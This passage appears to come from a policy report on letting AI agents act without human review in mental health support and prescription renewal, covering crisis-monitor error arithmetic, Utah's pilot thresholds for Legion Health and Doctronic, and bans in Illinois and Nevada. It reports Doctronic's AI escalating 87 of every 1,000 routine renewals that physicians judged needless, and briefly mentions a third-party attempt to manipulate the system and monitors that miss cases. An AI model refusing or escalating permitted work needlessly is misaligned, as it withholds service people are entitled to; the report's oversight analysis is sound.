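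An intervention rate doesn't show whether treatment works. Reviewers correct bad replies, but if a client gets bored and stops writing, there are no replies to correct. A service that justifies autonomy by comparing it with no care or with human care therefore has to measure clients' symptoms as well as the agent's errors. How to interpret an escalation rate also depends on the system's level. A level 3 system should stop often, so a very low rate may mean that it is continuing when it should ask for help.

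### A worked example for a support agent

Suppose a support agent handles 1,000 conversations a day, a little less than Grow Therapy's coach, and so reaches 100,000 in 100 days. A monitor reads each conversation and escalates signs of suicide or self-harm to a clinician. Let b be the share of conversations that contain such signs, s the monitor's sensitivity, and f the share of other conversations that it escalates by mistake. Then, in N conversations,

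missed cases = N × b × (1 − s)

escalations = N × [b × s + (1 − b) × f].

The Ash study provides rough values. Its AI judge read each conversation four times and flagged it if at least three readings agreed. In the random sample of 600, it flagged all six conversations that clinicians had identified and five of the other 594, so b is 1% and f is about 0.8%. The observed sensitivity was 100%, but six cases are too few to rule out a true sensitivity as low as 54%, so the example assumes 95%.

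Even 95% may be optimistic for a live monitor, because Slingshot used the judge only to audit finished conversations. In a set of 20,000 conversations, Ash's live classifier missed 80 in which clinicians confirmed suicidal or self-harm content. If all 456 conversations it flagged did contain such content, it missed about 15% of the conversations it should have caught. If only 1% of the 20,000 contained such content, it missed about 40%.

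With the assumed values, 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations contain signs of risk. The monitor catches 950, misses 50 and escalates 792 others by mistake. Clinicians therefore receive 1,742 escalations, or about 17 a day. If each takes 20 minutes, a clinician who can spend six hours a day on them can handle 18. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Missed per 100,000 | Escalations per 100,000 | Escalations per day | Escalations with real signs of risk |
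|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1%, s = 95%, f = 0.8% | 50 | 1,742 | 17 | 55% |
| Sensitivity is 54% | 460 | 1,332 | 13 | 41% |
| 2.2% of conversations contain signs of risk | 110 | 2,872 | 29 | 73% |
| 0.15% of conversations contain signs of risk | 8 | 941 | 9 | 15% |
| Sensitivity is 99%, but f is 5% | 10 | 5,940 | 59 | 17% |

A monitor that misses nearly half of the cases gives clinicians less work, so a falling escalation rate is not necessarily an improvement. The most sensitive monitor would need more than three clinicians a day instead of one. Slingshot's audit produced more false alarms than clinicians could keep reviewing. In September 2025 it flagged a conversation if any one of four readings raised a concern, which applied to 5.8% of conversations. To reduce the false alarms, the company began to require that three readings raise a concern, and the share fell to 2.2% in December.

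The company had some evidence that the stricter rule was safe. Of the September conversations, 318 had only one or two concerned readings, and reviewers found no failures among them. But finding no failures in a sample of 10,000 conversations rules out only rates above about 3 per 10,000, which is higher than the 2 critical failures per 10,000 that the panel in the running example would tolerate.

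#### The limit on missed crises

The panel's limit equals 20 missed cases per 100,000 conversations. If all 1,000 conversations with signs of risk count, the monitor needs a sensitivity of at least

1 − (20 / 1,000) = 98%.

The panel, however, defined a critical failure as missing a sign of immediate danger. If only 100 of the 1,000 conversations involve immediate danger, a monitor with 80% sensitivity would meet the limit while missing 20 of those 100 clients, a miss rate few clinicians would defend.

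A limit on missed crises per conversation becomes easier to meet as crises become rarer, even if the monitor gets no better at recognising them. The service should therefore also limit the share of crises it misses. The Angoff exercise suggested 2%, the share that a clinician just good enough to work unsupervised would miss. In this example, a 2% limit allows 2 missed cases of immediate danger per 100,000 conversations instead of 20.

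To demonstrate a miss rate below 2%, the service should plan for about 970 crises, the number calculated earlier for a true miss rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 involves immediate danger, the service would need more than two and a half years to see 970 real cases, so most of the evidence has to come from simulated crises. Clinicians should still investigate every real miss, because it may reveal a kind of client that the simulations left out.

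The chatbot's own replies can protect some clients whom the monitor misses. Ash's chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that its classifier missed. If the support agent did so at the same rate, about 2 of the 50 clients its monitor missed would get neither a clinician nor a crisis line. The service should count these 2 separately from the other 48, who would get a phone number but whose danger no clinician would know about.

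This second safeguard may be less reliable than 77 out of 80 suggests, because the audit found only the conversations that the AI judge flagged. The chatbot may also have missed hints that were too subtle for the judge. The three failures amount to 1.5 per 10,000 conversations, but the true rate could be as high as about 8 per 10,000 after allowing for chance and for the judge catching only 54% of cases.

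#### The limit on needless escalations

If the monitor mistakenly escalates 0.8% of ordinary conversations, a client who has 20 conversations a year has about a 15% chance of at least one needless escalation. At 5%, the chance is 64%. These escalations could teach clients to conceal distress. Suppose, using an invented figure, that one in ten clients stops mentioning suicidal thoughts after a needless escalation.

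Among 1,000 clients who become suicidal at the end of that year, 64 would have stopped disclosing because of escalations by the monitor with 99% sensitivity, and it would miss 9 of the rest, for a total of 73. With the 95% monitor, 15 would have stopped disclosing and 49 of the rest would be missed, for a total of 64. The monitor that does better in tests would therefore fail more clients in practice. The result would be reversed if only one client in 50 reacted to escalations this way, so a service should ask clients how they felt about an escalation and check whether they disclose less afterwards.

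#### Limits for this service

| What the service limits | Limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases of immediate danger | 2% of those cases | About 970 simulated crises, plus an investigation of every real miss |
| Needless escalations | 0.8% of ordinary conversations | A clinician's verdict on each escalation |
| All escalations | 18 per clinician per day | Staffing records, with nights counted separately |
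| Poor technique | 10% of conversations, the panel's median for minor failures | The ordinary record of supervised conversations |

A service should count nights separately because a daily average can hide them. Therabot's users wrote more at times associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night. A service with one clinician on a day shift could meet the limit of 18 and still have nobody available when clients most need a person.

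The limits can also conflict. If 2.2% of conversations turn out to contain signs of risk, the monitor will escalate 29 a day, too many for one clinician. The service should then add a clinician or take on fewer clients. Making the monitor less sensitive could bring the number back to 18, but the monitor would miss more people in danger.

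## How regulators decide: Utah's numerical thresholds and the states that forbid autonomous therapy

A clinic can't put limits like these into practice by itself. In most places only a licensed person may treat a patient or renew a prescription, so an agent can act alone only if a regulator allows it. Utah has allowed it for prescription renewals, and in one psychiatric pilot the state made autonomy depend on how often clinicians agree with the AI. Illinois and Nevada have forbidden AI to provide therapy, regardless of its record.

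### How Utah makes room for an agent

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which sets a rule aside for one company and one product. The agency that regulates the field must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For medicine, that is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The first term can't exceed 12 months, and the office can end an agreement at any time for any reason. The company gets relief from licensing enforcement, but patients can still sue it.

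State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

### Legion Health and the 98% rule

Legion Health is a virtual psychiatric clinic that has treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas. In Utah, its AI may renew a prescription only for a patient who is stable on a drug a clinician has already prescribed and who wants the same dose. The Utah Department of Commerce excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics, which leaves mostly common antidepressants and anti-anxiety drugs. A psychiatric hospitalisation in the past year also rules a patient out, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*.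 The AI must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

A clinician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription reaches a pharmacy, and agreement with the AI must exceed 98%. Clinicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions reach the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, they check a random sample every month. The thresholds allow at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the second. Meeting them is weak evidence about the AI's true error rate, as the earlier calculations showed.

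The state's summary of these terms doesn't define agreement or explain where 98% and 99% come from. Its other public account, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, doesn't either, and it describes the same stages without any percentages. It is therefore unclear whether several ordinary cases count as agreement. A clinician might approve a renewal but for 30 days instead of 90, the AI might escalate a patient whose prescription the clinician would have renewed, or a clinician might want a blood test first and then renew.

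The rule also treats all disagreements alike. If the AI overlooked signs of mania in four of the 250 patients and made no other mistakes, it would still pass, with an agreement rate of 98.4%. The mandatory escalations should prevent this, but they work only if the AI recognises the signs. Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, worries about how much the system relies on what patients report. Fox News' *AI chatbots refilling psych meds sparks debate* explains that they may not notice side effects, or may adjust their answers to get the refill. Kious also doubts that the pilot will do much for access, since patients must already be stable and under care to qualify. That objection seems right about people who have no psychiatrist, though faster renewals could still prevent gaps in treatment for those who have one.

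No one yet knows whether Legion meets its thresholds. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 2 December that the company planned to launch the pilot by the end of the year.

### Doctronic and the meaning of 250

Results exist for Doctronic, the first company Utah allowed to renew prescriptions with AI. Its pilot covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for asthma and high blood pressure and antidepressants such as sertraline and fluoxetine. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national dispensing database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician.

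The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Physicians review every renewal decision in advance for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists benchmarks for each stage, including the share of requests the AI approves and its rate of agreement with physicians, but sets no figure for any of them, so Doctronic could meet these terms with any rate the office was willing to accept.

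According to the state's FAQ, each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office still has to approve the move. The pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total. Accounts of the threshold have differed. The signed agreement refers to 250 patients, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class.

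The new rule is much better, because under the old one, 250 renewals of blood pressure pills could have led to autonomous renewal of antidepressants. The formulary sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If these are the groups, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance to move every drug out of the first stage. But a group can still be too broad. The "Mental Health and Brain Health" class also contains melatonin and drugs for dementia, migraine and Parkinson's disease, so its 250 prescriptions could include very few for depression.

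*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that Utah has since approved three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions. Nolla Health, which treats mild acne, and Expect Fitness, which provides physical therapy, run what the state calls care pathway pilots, in which AI can diagnose and treat a narrow set of conditions.

| | Legion Health | Doctronic | Care pathway pilots |
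|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew psychiatric drugs for stable patients | Renew about 190 common drugs | Diagnose and treat a narrow set of conditions |
| Review in advance | First 250 requests | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Every prescription, by two physicians |
| Condition for moving on | More than 98% agreement | Benchmarks without published figures, and the office's approval | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" over hundreds of cases |
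| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement | Next 1,000 patients | Weekly |
| Long-term sample | Monthly, size not stated | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must always block the AI or send the patient to a person. Counting missed hard stops separately fixes the main fault in Legion's rule, because an AI that overlooked four serious warnings could no longer pass. Oddly, the agreement threshold is lower for starting a treatment than for continuing one, which doesn't follow the office's stated principle of demanding more evidence as risk rises. This may be because a bad acne cream does less harm than a badly chosen antidepressant, but the FAQ doesn't give a reason.

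### Five months of Doctronic's results

Physicians reviewed everything during the first stage, so the pilot produced the kind of record on which an intervention rate depends. The state published results for the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports as percentages. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations. For every 1,000 requests, that means:

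| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as lab results | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

Doctronic doesn't have to meet Legion's 98% threshold, but the comparison shows how much depends on the missing definition.

| What counts as agreement | Calculation | Rate | Is it above 98%? |
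|---|---|---|---|
| The physician agreed with the AI's decision, whatever it was | 848 / 1,000 | 84.8% | No |
| The physician agreed with a recommended renewal | 655 / 720 | 91.0% | No |
| The AI did not recommend a renewal for which the physician wanted more information | 935 / 1,000 | 93.5% | No |
| The physician agreed with a recommended renewal or only wanted more information | 720 / 720 | 100% | Yes |

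The last definition has some justification. A physician who asks for a recent blood test may find it normal and renew the prescription, in which case the AI reached the right answer with too little evidence. The test might instead reveal a kidney problem, and the renewal would have been a mistake. The percentages don't distinguish between these cases. For Doctronic to exceed 98% on its recommended renewals, no more than 14 of the 65 requests for more information could count as disagreements.

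If all 65 count, the AI is far from meeting the threshold. An agent with a true disagreement rate of 9% would have about a one in a million chance of having four or fewer disagreements in 250 requests.

The same figures also show how well the AI recognises cases that need a person. Physicians thought that 258 of every 1,000 requests needed more than a routine renewal, and the AI escalated 193 of them (75%). For the other 65, the physicians wanted more information. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, officials describe the system as generally overcautious and approve of that. It was too cautious in 87 cases per 1,000, but it may not have been cautious enough in the 65 where physicians wanted more information.

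These 65 cases matter most for the decision to stop reviewing prescriptions before they go out. In the first stage, the physician gets the missing information before the patient gets the drug. In the second stage, the physician asks for it after the prescription has gone out. In the third stage, a 5–10% sample would include only three to seven of the 65. Even at full autonomy, the AI would still escalate 28% of requests to physicians.

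These results were worse than Doctronic's earlier evidence suggested. In its proposal to the state, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The study tested a different task, so the drop to 91% doesn't mean that the AI got worse. But at a 99.2% match rate, there would have been about 6 disagreements in the 720 recommended renewals instead of 65.

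### How serious the disagreements were

About three months into the pilot, the state reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that the reported disagreements carried no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk on a published rating scale. These ratings are useful because they grade failures by severity, as an expert panel would, but Doctronic supplied the analysis. The lack of incidents is weak evidence about the AI alone, because physicians approved every prescription before it was issued, so it mainly shows that the AI and the physicians together were safe.

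According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Officials present this as good news, and it may be if the standard is "no worse than clinicians". But if physicians agree with each other only about 91% of the time on renewals, a licensed physician in the AI's place would almost certainly fail a test that requires 98% agreement.

Legion's patients are a narrower group, and clinicians may agree about them more often. If they don't, Legion could still pass, most likely because reviewers either object only to clear errors or approve whatever the AI recommends. Objecting only to clear errors would be a sensible definition of disagreement if someone wrote it down. Legion's own clinicians may be doing the reviewing, so their employer's interests could affect borderline decisions.

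Outsiders have begun to check some of this. A third-party team that tried to manipulate Doctronic's system found possible weaknesses, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. The slides mention an independent evaluation and third-party validation of the reported data but give no results for either. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah announced outside evaluators along with its new pilots in October. For the validation to be useful, the evaluators should have physicians judge a sample of requests without seeing the AI's recommendation.

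Doctronic was still in the first stage in May 2026. Its initial term ran until October, and according to the FAQ, any continuation requires a new decision by the office.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also disputed that renewals are routine, writing that each one requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this, it wrote, may spend years on a poor treatment.

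The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and questioned whether the board could act outside a public meeting. They argued mainly that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal.

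That is a fairly good answer to the call for an immediate suspension, but not to the board's main objection, which applies to the later stages, when nobody reviews a renewal before the patient gets it. The complaint about consultation was also fair, particularly since Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its benchmarking results with the medical board. Under the procedure the state has since adopted, the board's working group on AI comments on proposals, and independent clinicians also review them.

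Other critics share the board's view of renewals. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argues that a renewal often requires judgement about overdue lab work, new side effects and changes in the patient's condition. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a clinician having to decide whether the drug caused a headache or rash that the patient mentions.

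The state's best reply is that many human renewals don't work this way. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes covering clinicians who approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they can't see. Utah also lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation. The office therefore compares the AI with a typical renewal rather than the careful one the board uses for comparison.

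The office concedes two weaknesses in its comparison. It has little national data on how closely clinicians review renewals, and, unlike the AI, a pharmacist or emergency physician with poor records can at least see the patient. Missing records matter most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers. In one of the memorandum's examples, a patient taking an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since the last prescription. A dispensing record wouldn't show the diagnosis, and the patient might not mention it.

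The office considered requiring access to each patient's full medical record, or a free telehealth appointment if the record was unavailable. It instead recommended requiring Doctronic only to encourage patients to choose one of these options and to record why any patient declines. A strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate and may benefit most. The memorandum also cites an estimate that failure to take medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If AI renewals prevented even a small share of those deaths, that benefit could justify some errors. But three months into the pilot, the office had data on errors and no robust evidence of benefits.

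The memorandum led to tighter rules for dangerous drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and requiring a physician to take over if a patient on a blood thinner reports any sign of bleeding. Flecainide and the sedative butalbital have since been removed from the formulary. Rules like these protect patients regardless of the AI's overall agreement rate, because they apply to the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

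### Who answers for a mistake

In a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its AI injures a patient, TechTarget reports. The policy office later found a similar problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. According to the FAQ, companies in the programme can no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must insure against it or cover the cost themselves. A licensed physician's name also appears on every prescription, but if that physician never sees most of them, the name may serve only to establish in advance who will be blamed.

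Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes its product substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The Doctronic agreement does little to prevent this. The company's proposal includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, but the three stages don't restart when the AI changes.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Health Affairs* that AI that works like a clinician needs a common licensing framework. He points out that doctors once trained to very uneven standards, and that licensing exists to protect patients from that. A common standard would at least stop each company from using its own threshold and definition of agreement. Utah is considering something similar. One long-term option in its slides would have the FDA evaluate an AI's training, the state monitor a "digital residency", and the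 licensing division then supervise the AI like any other practitioner.

### States that forbid autonomous therapy

No Utah pilot lets an AI conduct psychotherapy alone. The closest is a 2024 agreement with ElizaChat, which makes a wellness app for teenagers. The company must refer severe cases to a trusted adult, and if the app has conversations that would require a therapist's licence, the company has 30 days to fix the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. A 2025 Utah law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what they can do with personal information, but doesn't ban them.

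Illinois adopted a much stricter law in August 2025, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and some support tasks, such as preparing notes. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

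Illinois permits supervised operation for treatment plans and forbids autonomous operation for conversations with clients, regardless of the intervention rate. The law also bars professionals from letting AI detect emotions or mental states. Read literally, this could cover a monitor that screens messages for suicidal thoughts, the safeguard that services like Grow Therapy's depend on, even though the law is meant to protect clients.

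Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, in force since July 2025, prohibits companies from offering an AI system programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. Companies also may not claim or imply that their systems can provide such care. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. Licensed providers may use AI for administrative tasks, but not to treat patients directly.

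The Illinois and Nevada laws both leave a large gap. A general-purpose chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy can still discuss a user's depression for hours. Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy, and Nevada's ban covers systems specifically programmed to provide care. The laws most clearly affect companies that build chatbots for mental health and describe them that way.

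Most newer state laws regulate chatbots without banning them. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counts 33 health AI laws passed in 22 states this year, out of more than 280 bills. Seven states imposed requirements on consumer chatbots, and many of these requirements include provisions to protect users' mental health.

### The FDA and the European Union

Neither the FDA nor the European Union has set a numerical limit on how often a person must intervene. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health on 6 November 2025, when the agency had not yet authorised any. Members started with a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats adults with depression, then considered how the risks would change in other circumstances, for example if people could get it without a prescription. This resembles granting autonomy for one kind of work and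 one group of patients at a time. However, the committee only advises the FDA, and it gave developers no failure rate to aim for.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment under EU device rules. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For most systems, the article doesn't require a person to approve each output, so it allows review afterwards. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

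Article 14 is better than Utah's rules in one respect, because it treats the reviewer's ability to catch errors as part of the system's safety. Legion could satisfy a 98% rule with reviewers who approve everything, but under the EU's rule it would have to show that they were able to disagree. However, Article 14 gives a service no criterion for deciding when it has had enough supervision, and two companies could interpret "effective" oversight very differently.

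### A numerical threshold or a ban

A numerical threshold commits the company and the regulator in advance, and it also produces evidence that nobody would otherwise have. Before the Doctronic pilot, the company could cite urgent-care data in which its system matched clinicians 99.2% of the time. The public now also knows that physicians wanted more information in 9% of recommended renewals. If Utah had banned the product, critics and supporters would still be arguing from the urgent-care data.

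A regulator can gather the same evidence using discretion. Doctronic has no published threshold, so the office can keep it in the first stage for as long as it likes. The office can also let Doctronic leave that stage with a 91% agreement rate, and the company's critics would have no written standard to cite against the decision.

A ban is simpler to enforce. An inspector in Illinois has to establish only whether a licensed person conducted the therapy, without auditing thousands of transcripts or settling what counts as agreement. Companies can't meet a ban by choosing easy cases or lenient reviewers. A client in crisis also can't easily judge whether a chatbot is any good, and the same difficulty with therapists is a traditional reason for licensing them.

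Under the ban, someone in Illinois who can't get a therapist can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot, but not to one built for therapy by a clinic whose staff monitor the conversations. If the ban pushes people from monitored chatbots to general-purpose ones, it could make them less safe, though nobody has measured how often that happens. The ban also sets no standard that a better agent could meet, so even very good evidence would change nothing until legislators reopened the question.

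Utah's and Illinois's rules conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different tasks. A second clinician can check a renewal decision (renew, refuse or find out more) against a record. Therapy replies can't be checked this way, and the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study barely agreed on which ones were good. A 98% threshold for therapy would therefore mostly measure how tolerant the reviewers were. A threshold makes sense for renewals, and a ban is hard to justify while physicians themselves approve requests from a queue. A restriction on autonomous therapy is reasonable for now, though it would be easier to defend with an exception for monitored trials like Therabot's and a date on which legislators must review it.

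Utah could improve its rule without much extra work. Before Legion starts, the state could publish what counts as a disagreement and make any missed hard stop a reason to stay in the first stage, as it already does for the care pathway pilots. It could also have two physicians judge a sample of the 250 requests without seeing the AI's recommendation or each other's answers. If they agreed with each other 95% of the time and Legion's reviewers agreed with the AI 99% of the time, the state would have good reason to examine the reviewers before letting the AI work alone.
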